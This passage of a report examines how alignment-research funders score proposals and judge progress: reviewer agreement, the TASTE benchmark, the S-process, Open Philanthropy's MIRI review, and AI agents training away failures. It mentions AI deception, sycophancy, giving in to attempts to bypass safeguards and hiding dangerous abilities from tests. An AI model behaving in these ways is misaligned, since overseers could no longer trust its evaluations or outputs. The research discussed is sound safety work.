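The same model applies to Calder's narrow defeat. On a ten-point scale, a reliability of 0.2 could mean that true quality has a standard deviation of one point and each reviewer's error has a standard deviation of two. If both follow a bell curve and each proposal has two readers, a proposal whose average score is 0.3 points higher than another's has about a 53% chance of being the better one. A two-point lead raises that chance to only about 72%.

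Extra reviewers help only if their errors are independent. If all 16 reviewers learned in the same graduate programme that mathematical theory never helps with real AI systems, they will all underrate a good theoretical proposal, and their average score will be very reliable but too low. A programme therefore also needs to check validity, meaning whether high scores go to the research it wants.

### How often reviewers agree

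In an experiment that copied the NIH's review process, Carnes and Pier's team had 43 reviewers judge the same group of 25 grant applications (*Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, 2017). The scores reviewers gave when working alone had a reliability of 0.08. In a 2018 analysis of these individual scores, Elizabeth Pier and colleagues found that two ratings of the same application were no closer, on average, than two ratings of different applications.

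This result probably makes reviewers look worse than they are, because all 25 applications had eventually won NIH funding. When every proposal is good, Q is small and reliability falls, even if the reviewers are equally careful. In the example above, halving the standard deviation of quality would lower one reviewer's reliability from 0.20 to 0.06. AISI's assessment panel had a similar problem because staff had already removed about 87% of the applications, including most of the obviously weak ones.

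But a narrow range of quality can't be the whole explanation. In a larger experiment, 412 scientists each reviewed three of 48 NIH proposals, half of which had not won funding. Three reviewers together had a reliability of only about 0.2. By the Spearman-Brown formula, that means one reviewer's reliability was about 0.08, and the NIH would need 12 reviewers per proposal to reach 0.5.

Reviewers agree much more readily on which applications to reject than on which to fund. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding Applications*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application deserved funding for 81% to 82% of the poorer applications, but for only 33% to 35% of the top-scoring ones. Pairs with more expertise agreed no more often. This may be partly because a serious flaw is easy to point out, while two people can admire different things in a good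 proposal.

Choosing different kinds of reviewers might not help much either. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) analysed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. It examined factors including the reviewers' experience, expertise and similarity to one another, the research area and the depth of the review. Several were related to agreement, but most of the effects were small.

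The best evidence from a field close to alignment on how consistently panels judge work comes from NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that in 2021 the organisers sent 10% of submitted papers to two separate committees, neither of which knew the other existed. The committees disagreed on 203 (23%) of the 882 papers still under review when the first scores came out. If each committee had accepted the same share of papers at random, they would have disagreed on about 35%.

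The two committees disagreed on 23% of the papers, but each rejected about half (50.6%) of those the other accepted. Each accepted a little under a quarter of the papers. On 24 papers, each committee was unanimous, but they reached opposite verdicts. A similar experiment in 2014 gave nearly the same result. Its committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers, and the second rejected 49.5% of those the first had accepted. The conference grew more than fivefold between the two experiments, so growth doesn't seem to have made its decisions more arbitrary, though the 2014 sample was small.

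Selecting fewer papers made the choices more arbitrary. In 2021 the two committees picked 29 and 25 papers for special presentations, and only three papers were on both lists. Luck should play a much larger part in selection at a programme that funds 3% of its applicants than at one that funds a third.

Luck may have mattered less at the Alignment Project's final stage, because 59% of the proposals were funded. If a second AISI panel had chosen at random from the same 101 proposals, it would have replaced about 41% of the funded projects. If the two panels had instead disagreed 35% less than chance would predict, like the NeurIPS committees, the second would have replaced about 26%, or 16 of the 60. This is only a rough guide, because NeurIPS reviewers judge finished papers, and reviewers of proposals have to guess more.

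Few funders can review every proposal twice to measure the noise in their own reviews. *The Review Lottery* (2026) estimated noise from ordinary reviews at ICLR, another large machine learning conference. With three reviewers per paper, its simulation of two committees matched the disagreement that NeurIPS had measured in 2021. A programme that keeps its reviewers' original scores could do the same, but 60 scores from one small round would give a very imprecise estimate.

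### Scores and later results

Reviewers could disagree a great deal and still, on average, pick out better research. Danielle Li, whose study of NIH reviewers working close to an applicant's field found both bias and expertise, tested this with fellow economist Leila Agha in a 2015 paper, reprinted in Science in the Classroom's *Does peer review choose the best science?* They counted the publications, citations and patents that followed from 137,215 grants the NIH funded from 1980 to 2008. They left out rejected applications because funding itself helps scientists publish, so comparing funded and rejected applications would have made the reviewers look better than they were.

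Li and Agha compared grants that the same committee had reviewed in the same year, and accounted for the applicants' publications, past grants, experience and institutions. Among applicants with similar records, grants with scores one standard deviation worse (about ten places on a scale of 100) produced about 15% fewer citations and 7% fewer publications. The reviewers had therefore learned something from the proposals that the applicants' records did not show.

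About 1% of the grants had scores in the worse half of the scale, and officials must have funded most of these ahead of proposals with better scores. Among these grants, the ones with worse scores had more citations. Perhaps the officials had spotted something that the committees missed, as the directors at ARPA-E may have done. But officials would need a very good reason to fund a proposal with a terrible score, so these grants were hardly typical of proposals that scored badly.

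*NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, 2016) reanalysed the same data, keeping only the 102,740 grants with scores in the best 20%, since the NIH now rarely funds anything below that. Within this group, scores accounted for about 1% of the variation in productivity. If one grant with above-average citations and one with below-average citations were picked at random, the more cited grant would have the better score about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

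The two analyses are compatible. In the second, each place further down the scale was associated with about ten fewer citations, so a difference of ten places would mean about 100 fewer. But citations varied so widely, with a standard deviation of 574 in the full data, that a gap of 100 is little help in predicting which of two particular grants will be cited more. Among grants with the best possible score, 17% never received a citation.

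Grants with scores in the top 2% did receive more citations than the rest, while those between 3% and 20% were hard to tell apart. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* concludes that panels may be able to recognise the very best proposals and the poor ones but not to rank those in between. It also suggests that the top grants may have stood out because famous scientists attract both high scores and citations. Li and Agha tried to allow for fame using applicants' past papers and grants, but these don't capture it completely.

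For a fund like the Alignment Project, the top 2% of 800 applications would be 16 proposals. It is unknown whether the NIH pattern would hold here, but if it did, reviewers' scores would help find those 16 but would be a poor way to choose the other 44 from the shortlist. Citations are also a doubtful measure of the value of alignment research, because a short report showing that a popular method fails could save several teams a year of work and rarely be cited.

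### Ten researchers and 135 safety proposals

There is little direct evidence on how well experts judge alignment proposals. The most useful source is *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), which presents a benchmark for testing whether AI models can judge safety research. Building the benchmark first required finding out how far people agreed in their judgements of that research.

Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 short research proposals, three for each of 45 questions. One question was why defences against malicious instructions pass their tests and then fail in use. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5. For each question, four of them scored the proposals alone, then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores.

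Before the discussions, a researcher's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of the researchers in the other pair 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Proposals by the same model in answer to the same question may differ less than real applications do, which would make agreement harder. Still, a programme should not assume that safety researchers share a clear sense of which projects are good.

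Baig and colleagues then looked for cases where agreement was higher. When a researcher reported strong confidence after the discussion, agreement with the other pair was 68%. When that researcher had also scored the two proposals at least two points apart, it rose to about 80%. Baig and colleagues built the benchmark from proposal pairs that met both conditions, and limited how often any proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs, each with one researcher's confident preference as the right answer.

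They estimated that other experts would give this answer 77% of the time. For some pairs, nobody outside the first researcher's discussion had scored both proposals, so they compared one independent score for each. For the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both, agreement was 83%. Both figures describe easy cases, chosen because somebody was sure of the answer, while proposals near a funding line are more like the pairs that the benchmark leaves out.

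Recordings of the discussions show why the researchers disagreed. The figures below cover 129 disagreements, which an AI model sorted by their main cause.

| Main cause of disagreement | Share |
| --- | --- |
| Different expectations, such as whether a technique will work on other models | 23% |
| Different weights on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
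| One researcher did not know of earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear whether the proposal had to answer the question | 5% |
| Other | 18–19% |

Misreadings and gaps in someone's knowledge account for about a quarter of the disagreements, and a panel can correct each one in a few minutes. It can reduce arguments about how to weight the criteria by saying in advance how much novelty matters. But more careful reading won't settle a disagreement about how future AI systems will behave.

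The researchers also had little time. A commenter on the online forum LessWrong calculated that reading and discussion in *TASTE* took about ten minutes per proposal. This isn't unreasonable for proposals of only about 280 words, but a real panel would want to check the earlier literature. All the proposals were for experiments, so they are no evidence of how well a panel would judge learning theory or economics.

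Even complete agreement between the experts would not show that they had picked the research that would do most to make AI safe, because nobody carried out the 135 projects. If the ten researchers all overrated projects that two people can finish in four months, anyone who made the same mistake would score higher on the benchmark. The researchers came from only two organisations, the research centre Constellation and the fellowship programme MATS, which makes a shared outlook more likely.

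### AI models as reviewers

A model that judged proposals well could read all 800 applications to the Alignment Project in an afternoon. Baig and colleagues tested 19 models on the 92 pairs. The best, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the experts' preferences 60% of the time. All the others scored close to 50%, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the strongest models on general tests. Fable 5 reached 60% only at its highest reasoning effort, and scored 48% at low effort.

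With only 92 pairs, each model's result could be off by about ten percentage points, so a score slightly below 50% doesn't mean that a model prefers bad research. Some of the errors look easy to fix. Models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the original question, although they had been told not to. On the 74 pairs where the two proposals answered different questions, Fable 5 scored 69%.

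Some models' estimates of how likely experts were to prefer one proposal over another changed by up to 25 percentage points when the two proposals appeared in the opposite order. A programme that uses a model should run every comparison in both orders and ignore the result if the preferred proposal changes.

Models may disagree with safety researchers partly because the researchers are wrong, and the data behind *TASTE* cannot rule this out. But a funder that let a model choose projects would be betting that this is true, and would struggle to explain the decision to the people it rejected.

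Sixteen runs of one model are also a poor substitute for 16 reviewers. If the model marks proposals down for unfamiliar terminology, it will probably do so in every run, so the errors are far from independent and the Spearman-Brown formula doesn't apply. An applicant could also use the same model to polish a proposal until it scored well.

For now, models are more useful for catching reviewers' mistakes. For example, a reviewer could write a short summary of the proposal, and a model could point out where the summary contradicts the proposal or list earlier work that the reviewer hasn't mentioned. The reviewer would check these points and keep or change the score. This deals with two of the causes in the table above without giving the model a vote.

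Reviewers may also be reading more AI-written proposals than they realise. In December 2025, Baig and colleagues entered two in a real selection meeting for Anthropic's research fellowship, where they competed against proposals by researchers at Anthropic, Redwood Research and AISI. One ranked 37th out of 74 and the other ranked last, and nobody noticed that a model had written them. Two proposals are a small sample, but the 37th-place ranking suggests that fluent writing is now weak evidence that applicants understand the problem.

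### Averaging, discussion and champions

Averaging scores takes little effort and limits how much damage one careless reviewer can do. It also treats a proposal with scores of 6, 6 and 6 the same as one with 10, 5 and 3. A programme that can tolerate some failures may prefer the second if the 10 comes from a reviewer who saw a possibility the others missed.

Many panels discuss the proposals before settling on final scores. In Carnes and Pier's experiment, discussion raised agreement within a panel from 0.08 to 0.67, but agreement between different panels that had discussed the same applications was −0.05, slightly worse than chance. Members had persuaded one another within each panel, but the panels had reached different conclusions, so a chair can't tell from a panel's agreement alone whether it has found the better proposals.

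At NeurIPS, discussion and the authors' replies barely mattered. The correlation between the two committees' average scores was 0.575 before and 0.586 after.

*TASTE* gives a more hopeful result for talking in pairs. After discussion, researchers' strongly confident judgements agreed with the other pair's 68% of the time. When Baig and colleagues instead averaged each strongly confident judgement with the discussion partner's original score, agreement was 57%. This suggests that the conversations added something that simple averaging did not. But the 68% comes from only 58 comparisons, so the true figure could be from about 56% to 80%. Across all judgements, agreement fell from 53% before discussion to 49% after. Discussion may help people recognise which of their opinions are well founded without improving the others.

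Who speaks, and what they say, also affects the outcome. Misha Teplitskiy and colleagues tested this with 277 medical school scientists and 47 research proposals in *Do Experts Listen to Other Experts?* (2019). Each scientist scored proposals alone, then could revise those scores after seeing invented scores attributed to other reviewers. Women changed their scores 13% more often than men, and the most highly cited scientists changed theirs 24% less often than others. In an open discussion, a panel's final score may therefore move toward the opinion of its most famous member, even if that member knows no more than the rest.

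*Conservatism Gets Funded?* (Jacqueline Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2022) covers 369 reviewers and 97 projects in two real funding competitions. Reviewers lowered their scores more after seeing lower scores from others than they raised them after seeing higher ones. After seeing low scores, they also looked harder for weaknesses. Sharing scores therefore tends to lower a divisive proposal's score, which is a problem for a programme that wants unusual ideas.

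These experiments used numbers on a screen. A good chair can run a better conversation by collecting written scores beforehand, asking the most junior member to speak first, and starting with what each person likes about the proposal. The discussion can concentrate on facts, such as whether anyone has already tried the method, where talking is most likely to correct a mistake. Members can then rescore in private.

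A champion rule lets one member fund a proposal over the others' objections. ARPA-E's directors similarly funded some projects with low review scores, and these performed about as well as the rest. But disagreement among reviewers may do little to predict a project's success. *Do funding applications where peer reviewers disagree have higher citations?* examined 227 funded biomedical applications, with a median of ten reviewers each. Applications with better average scores tended to receive more citations, but those with a wider spread of scores did not.

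That study can't show whether champions are a good idea, because it includes only applications that scored well enough to get funded. A proposal with one passionate supporter and nine sceptics usually wouldn't have been funded. Still, the study gives a reason to ask champions for an argument as well as a high score. The champion could write half a page on what the other panellists have missed and what early result would prove the champion wrong.

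### Drawing lots

If scores can't separate the proposals in the middle, a programme can stop using them to rank those proposals. Fang and colleagues suggest that NIH reviewers identify the best 20% of applications and let the agency choose among them at random or according to its priorities. New Zealand's Health Research Council already used a lottery for its Explorer Grants, which fund unconventional research.

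A lottery is fair to applicants whom reviewers tend to underrate for reasons unrelated to their work, such as being at a little-known university, provided they get into the draw. Reviewers are also less tempted to lower a rival's score by half a point, because so small a difference no longer determines which projects near the funding line get funded. Rejected applicants are told, often correctly, that they were unlucky.

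A lottery is hardest to justify for the best proposals, because scores in that range had some predictive value at the NIH. These proposals should be funded without a draw. A lottery can also select an unbalanced set of projects. If six of the 14 proposals in a draw are tests for deception, a programme could fund five of those tests and no theory. It can avoid this by holding a separate draw for each field.

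A lottery saves little work unless the reviewers stop early. If a panel spends two days ranking every proposal and then draws lots, it discards the ranking it made. It would do better to ask its reviewers only whether each proposal is outstanding, good enough or not good enough.

### The S-process

Under both scoring and lotteries, a project usually gets all its money or none. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, financed mainly by Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers who built Skype, supports work on AI safety and other long-term risks. It instead appoints several recommenders, who each state how much the next dollar to an applicant would be worth, given what the applicant has already received.

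A recommender might think that an organisation's first $100,000 is extremely valuable because it pays for the lead researcher, while anything beyond $300,000 would be better spent elsewhere. The recommender draws a curve showing how the value of each additional dollar falls as the grant grows, and does the same for every other applicant. Software then simulates the recommenders taking turns to give away small amounts. On each turn, the money goes to the applicant for whom that recommender most values the next dollar, taking into account what the others have already given. The recommenders discuss the results and adjust their curves, and the funders make the final decision.

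An invented example shows how this differs from averaging. A programme has £300,000 and three applicants. One team wants £150,000 to build a test for hidden abilities, another wants £150,000 to repeat a famous experiment, and a third wants £100,000 to develop a theory of how AI systems learn goals. Three panel members score each project from 1 to 10.

| Applicant | Theorist | Experimentalist | Security researcher | Average |
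| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Test | 6 | 9 | 7 | 7.3 |
| Repeat experiment | 6 | 7 | 8 | 7.0 |
| Theory | 10 | 2 | 2 | 4.7 |

Under averaging, the test and the repeat experiment get £150,000 each and the theory gets nothing.

For the S-process, the members say how much they think each successive £50,000 of funding for a project would be worth. All three think funding the repeat experiment becomes much less valuable after the first £50,000, because that amount would pay for the main result and the rest would go on variations.

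| Next £50,000 for | Theorist | Experimentalist | Security researcher | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Test, first | 5 | 9 | 6 | 6.7 |
| Test, second | 3 | 7 | 5 | 5.0 |
| Test, third | 2 | 4 | 4 | 3.3 |
| Repeat experiment, first | 5 | 6 | 8 | 6.3 |
| Repeat experiment, second | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.0 |
| Repeat experiment, third | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Theory, first | 10 | 1 | 1 | 4.0 |
| Theory, second | 8 | 0 | 0 | 2.7 |

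Each member controls £100,000 and gives it away in two turns of £50,000.

1. The theorist gives £50,000 to the theory (10).
2. The experimentalist gives £50,000 to the test (9).
3. The security researcher gives £50,000 to the repeat experiment (8).
4. The theorist gives the theory its second £50,000 (8).
5. The experimentalist gives the test its second £50,000 (7).
6. The security researcher prefers the test's third £50,000 (4) to the repeat experiment's second (3).

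The test ends up with £150,000, the repeat experiment with £50,000 and the theory with £100,000.

Part of this change comes from asking members to value each further £50,000 separately. If the panel had averaged the values in the second table and funded the six highest, the test would still have received £150,000, but the repeat experiment would have received £100,000 and the theory £50,000. Letting each member spend a share of the budget moved £50,000 from the repeat experiment to the theory. A programme that wants to account for declining value but distrusts lone enthusiasts could ask for the separate values and average them, without giving members their own shares.

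The S-process protects projects that one informed person loves and most people don't understand. Multiplying all of one member's values by ten would have no effect in this example, because each member's choices depend only on that member's own ranking. Under averaging, a reviewer who gives favourites a 10 and everything else a 1 has more influence than a colleague who gives moderate scores.

But recommenders can game it in other ways. A recommender who expects the others to fund a popular project can understate its value and save money for a personal favourite. If everybody does this, the popular project may get nothing. Conflicts of interest also become more serious, because a recommender with a third of the budget could fund a former student's project without anyone else's support. The programme would have to remove that applicant from the recommender's list.

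A team that asked for £150,000 to employ two people may be unable to do anything useful with a partial grant of £50,000, so recommenders need to know the smallest grant that would work. The curves also take time to draw, and a recommender who has spent 20 minutes reading an application may not know how the value of the fourth £50,000 differs from that of the third. The S-process is a well-designed answer to some known problems, but nobody has shown that it picks better research, and there appears to be no published experiment comparing it with averaging on the same applications.

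### A round for 30 proposals

If each of the invented programme's 30 proposals had four readers, the six panel members would have 120 readings to do. The panel can cut this by about a quarter by assigning extra readers only to the proposals that need them.

Two readers first score each proposal separately, without seeing each other's comments. The panel funds the four proposals with the highest averages and rejects the lowest 12. The remaining 14 each get two more readers, which brings the total to 88 readings, or about 15 per member. Exactly four panel members know each field, so the chair needs an outside reader whenever one of them must withdraw.

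The panel then discusses the 14 proposals and rescores them in private. If one reviewer's scores have a reliability of 0.2, the average of four reviewers' scores has a reliability of 0.5, which is still too low to trust small differences. Three of the six remaining grants could therefore go to the proposals with the highest average scores, one to a proposal that a member champions in writing, and two to proposals drawn by lot from those that at least three of the four reviewers would be happy to fund. The exact split is a matter of judgement, but the programme should fix it before anyone opens a proposal, so that nobody can choose a split to favour a friend.

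Under the same model, one or two of the 12 proposals rejected after two readings would belong among the best ten. The real number may be lower, since reviewers agree more about weak proposals than about strong ones. The programme can reduce it further by letting each member move one rejected proposal back into the middle group. The member only has to read the proposal and write a paragraph explaining the choice.

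## Judging whether funded research has made progress

The invented programme has funded ten projects, and after a year its panel has to decide which of them still deserve money. One team promised a test that shows whether an AI model is hiding a dangerous ability, and it now reports success. The panel can ask four questions about that report:

- Did the team deliver what it promised?
- Is the work correct?
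- Does it bear on the alignment problem?
- Would it have happened anyway?

A project can do well on one of these questions and badly on another. The team may have delivered a working test on time, with sound statistics, but the test may find only abilities hidden in the way the team hid them. Or the test may be excellent, but a company published an equally good one three months earlier.

### The evidence for each answer

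| Question | Useful evidence | Who can judge it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Did the team deliver? | Milestone reports, code, papers | Programme staff |
| Is it correct? | A rerun of the experiment on new models, or a line-by-line check of a proof | Specialists outside the team |
| Does it bear on alignment? | Results on more capable models, and a written argument about who would use the work and how | Alignment researchers with different outlooks |
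| Would it have happened anyway? | What rejected applicants, other funders and rival teams did | Programme staff, after asking those people |

Delivery is the easiest to check, because someone with a list of milestones can see in an afternoon whether the code runs and the paper exists. Checking correctness takes more skill and time. To check the hidden-ability test, an outside specialist could run its code on a model the team had never used and see whether it still works.

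A panel can ask the team to write down what would have to be true of future systems for the work to help, since no experiment on today's models can settle whether it will be relevant to them.

Funders seldom examine what would have happened without their money. Open Philanthropy, then a joint initiative of the foundation Good Ventures and the charity evaluator GiveWell, was an early exception in 2015. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, had invited research proposals on making AI robust and beneficial. According to GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant*, Open Philanthropy's staff and an adviser read the first-round applications before deciding whether to add money. They found that the $6 million available would leave a number of promising proposals unfunded.

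Open Philanthropy then contributed $1,186,000. In a review of the grant, Open Philanthropy (2017) asked which projects it was responsible for funding and what those projects had achieved. A funder that joins others should ask this, because otherwise each funder can claim credit for all the projects.

AISI could make a similar check cheaply by waiting a year and then asking the 41 shortlisted teams it did not fund whether they had done the work anyway. If ten had, that would suggest that about a quarter of the funded projects would have gone ahead without AISI's money. The true share would probably be higher, because the funded teams had stronger proposals and could more easily have found money elsewhere.

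AI progress can also make a project unnecessary, as David Dalrymple expected when he cancelled ARIA's £18 million phase. A panel should therefore ask what a general-purpose model will be able to do by the time a project ends.

### How the Alignment Project follows its grants

The Alignment Project pays grants monthly in arrears, which gives it good control over delivery. An average grant of £450,000 over 18 months comes to £25,000 a month, so if a team stopped working and reporting, the project would lose little more than one month's payment.

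Under its guidance, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) decides how often a team must report while the team is preparing its full proposal, based on the milestones and how much help the team needs from its research sponsor. AISI supplies the reporting templates. It told applicants that reporting should be in proportion to the project's length and value, and would typically include agreed financial and non-financial measures as well as the monthly call. Sponsors may arrange meetings to discuss findings, but there are no compulsory laboratory visits.

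AISI's own team reviews the final report, which covers outcomes, findings and deliverables, along with any financial and impact assessments AISI requires. Deliverables can be papers, code, simulations, experiments, services or prototypes.

This system suits a team building a prototype better than one trying to prove a theorem. Suppose a team promises to prove by month six that a training method always produces honest answers, and in month four it finds a counterexample. The counterexample may be more useful than the proof would have been, but the team has missed its milestone. AISI can avoid the problem by agreeing milestones such as "find out whether the method always produces honest answers", which the team can meet with either result.

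AISI's rules for applicants leave the other three questions largely unchecked. They don't require anyone outside the programme to rerun an experiment or check a proof. A sponsor may well notice a mistake, but also helped to design the project. Reviewers judge relevance before the project starts, and the rules don't require anyone to judge it again at the end. Applicants have to declare money from other sources, which gives AISI some idea of what they could have done without the grant, but they don't have to say so directly. AISI may do more than its rules require.

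No evaluation of the 60 projects appears to have been published. In August 2026, UK AISI's page on the programme gave the number of grants and their total value, but no results. It is too early to expect many results, because some teams will still be working in late 2027, though individual teams may already have released papers.

When the final reports arrive, AISI could draw 12 of the 60 at random and send each to two outside specialists, one to check the work and one to judge its relevance. That would take only 24 readings. Random selection matters because programme staff choosing the examples will naturally pick the ones they are proud of.

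### Open Philanthropy's review of MIRI in 2016

The best documented outside review of an alignment agenda is now ten years old. It examined work by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit founded in 2000. Since 2013, MIRI had worked mainly on "agent foundations", a mathematical theory of how an ideal reasoner should think and make decisions. Few people outside MIRI worked on these problems, and Open Philanthropy found it hard to tell whether MIRI was making progress.

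Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for its most noteworthy results from the previous 18 months, with a preference for work by newer staff. This would help to show what an additional researcher might contribute. It also avoided older papers that Paul Christiano, one of the funder's advisers, might have worked on. MIRI sent five:

- *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL*, which built software that lets a system of formal logic reason about its own proofs;
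- *Optimal Predictors*, an unfinished draft;
- *Inductive Coherence*;
- *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*;
- an unpublished result called logical induction.

The reflection paper was about a problem an AI system might face if it had to check a new version of itself before installing it. The other four were about logical uncertainty, which means assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that are too hard to check. For instance, someone who has seen many digits of π but can't calculate a much later one should think it as likely to be a 5 as a 3.

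Four of the twelve reviewers were Open Philanthropy's technical advisers: Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic. The other eight, all anonymous, were seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Two advisers and one or two of the outside reviewers read each of the four written papers. Logical induction was still confidential, so only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, a member of Open Philanthropy's staff, reviewed it. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda, and the staff and advisers then met for a day to discuss their findings.

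Open Philanthropy gave the two groups different questions. *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (Soares, 2016) includes an email in which Open Philanthropy's programme officer, Nick Beckstead, explains the division. The outsiders would judge whether the arguments were reasonable, whether the results were new and how hard they were to obtain. The advisers would judge how far the results advanced MIRI's agenda, and whether more results like them would reduce the risks from AI.

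The reflection paper's reviews in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) show why it made sense to separate these questions. The outside reviewer estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately, and noted that the paper never tried its method on a real program that updates itself. Both advisers wrote that they were poorly qualified to judge the technical side. On relevance, one thought the work about as promising as other safety research, while the other thought it less promising than usual because future AI systems would probably not reason by proving theorems.

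Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made fairly limited progress, and that its agenda had little potential to reduce risk compared with other research the funder might support. It was especially tentative about the agenda's potential. Reviewers found most of the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", though the reflection paper was a notable exception. According to the staff's summary, the advisers thought the total output was what an intelligent graduate student without a supervisor might produce in one to three years. The advisers also strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years.

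Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 anyway. It had considered $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers. It made the grant partly because it doubted its own assessment. Few people were clearly qualified to judge the work, and Christiano, who had thought about such questions the longest, tended to be the most optimistic. Open Philanthropy also valued MIRI's early work on explaining the alignment problem, hoped to encourage a wider variety of approaches, and wanted to compensate MIRI's senior staff for the time the review had taken.

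Even after all this work, the staff thought they could have argued for any amount from nothing to $1.5 million a year. A careful review of theoretical research will probably not give a panel a precise answer.

### MIRI's reply and the later grants

Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, accepted much of the criticism. In its announcement of the grant, MIRI (2016) called the reviews "generally negative" and the criticisms generally reasonable. It objected mainly to the reviewers' assessments of *Inductive Coherence* and *Asymptotic Convergence*, because these papers had led directly to logical induction, which MIRI considered much more important.

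Soares agreed that neither paper was particularly compelling alone. One showed how to assign probabilities that respect logical relationships, so that two statements that can't both be true never have probabilities adding up to more than 1. The other showed how to learn from patterns, such as the frequency of digits in π. The interesting discovery was that the simple methods for the two tasks did not fit together, and trying to combine them had led to logical induction. Soares had counted the pair as a single result, but each paper had different outside reviewers. A panel can avoid this mistake by asking the team which papers belong together.

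Soares had also predicted the reviews, giving *Inductive Coherence* a 20% chance of a good verdict from an outside reviewer and *Asymptotic Convergence* an 8% chance. He was right about the general tone, but he gave the reflection paper only a 10% chance, and it impressed its outside reviewer. Asking for predictions was a good idea because it prevented MIRI from claiming afterwards that it had expected a different kind of verdict.

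MIRI's senior researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky made a more basic objection before the reviews began. He expected the ideas that eventually made AI safe to have simple cores that would seem obvious to a reviewer who had not struggled with the problem. If so, judging results by how hard they were to obtain would penalise the most useful work. The objection has some merit, since a clear statement of a problem can be valuable without containing difficult mathematics. But most simple ideas are not important, and a reviewer's being unimpressed by one is not evidence that it is. MIRI would have needed some other sign of progress, such as researchers elsewhere using its ideas.

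Open Philanthropy had planned a deeper reassessment after two years, but it acted sooner and in 2017 awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years. Open Philanthropy (2017) gave two main reasons. A machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation and an interest in AI safety had written a very positive review of logical induction. The funder had also made several more grants in the field, so it worried less that a large grant to MIRI would look like a strong endorsement. Its advisers were still, on balance, sceptical, but it was now more confident that the research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable".

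The grant was meant to cover about half of MIRI's budget, provided MIRI could raise the other half elsewhere. MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) explains that the funder usually avoided paying more than half so that organisations would not rely on it too heavily. This also meant that MIRI's survival did not depend entirely on one funder's technical judgement.

A further grant in 2019 was worth $2,652,500 over two years. Open Philanthropy's view of the advantages and drawbacks had changed little, and a committee set the amount by combining its members' judgements. In 2020, Open Philanthropy recommended another $7,703,750, bringing the total for the four grants to about $14.6 million.

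The agent foundations team left MIRI at the end of June 2024 to continue as independent researchers. According to MIRI, AI had advanced so quickly that Soares and Yudkowsky had become increasingly pessimistic about such work producing significant results in time. MIRI still praised the team's work, but its leaders had turned to other priorities, chiefly persuading governments and the public to halt the development of the most advanced AI.

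The advisers' warning about deep learning has held up well, because deep learning produced the rapid progress that discouraged MIRI's leaders. But they gave up on the agenda for lack of time, and never concluded that its mathematics was wrong, so the episode is better evidence that the advisers understood the timing than the theory.

### What measurable targets can do

MIRI's reviewers had no numerical measure of progress. Research with a measurable target avoids many of their difficulties, because the panel and the team can agree in advance what would count as success. However, the measure may improve without any progress on the underlying problem.

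*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) showed how quickly research can go when there is a good target. The study covered ten failures, including deception, sycophancy (flattering the user), invented facts and giving in to attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. For each failure, five AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 searched the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on a small open model. Each attempt was allowed about 30 minutes on one chip, and the whole search up to 48 hours.

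Three to five public benchmarks measured each failure. The agents' score on a benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that they achieved:

share = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score).

If a model gave honest answers 60% of the time before training and 90% afterwards, the share would be 0.30 / 0.40, or 0.75. Chen and colleagues combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which multiplies the shares and takes the root that matches the number of benchmarks. If the shares on three benchmarks are 0.75, 0.75 and 0, the ordinary average is 0.5 but the geometric mean is 0, so an agent couldn't succeed by improving on two benchmarks and ignoring the third.

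The agents reduced all ten failures. The leading method for each failure also did better than the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the methods chosen for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. The researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. These checks make it much less likely that the methods merely exploit one test. When the agents worked toward a single benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to others.

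Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, compared with 20% for the human researchers.

The comparison was uneven, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The people had up to eight hours to develop an idea and could not revise it after seeing a result, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck. The study is good evidence that agents can search through many methods cheaply, at about $4 an hour compared with the $150 an hour that the human researchers received. It is much weaker evidence about which group would do better if both could keep experimenting.

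The result is most relevant to a panel when it considers whether work would have happened anyway. If a team asks for a year's salary to reduce sycophancy on public benchmarks, the panel should ask what a group of AI agents could do in a weekend. The team may have a good answer, for example that existing benchmarks miss the most harmful kind of sycophancy. In that case, building a better benchmark would be a stronger proposal than improving the score on an old one.

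### How targets mislead

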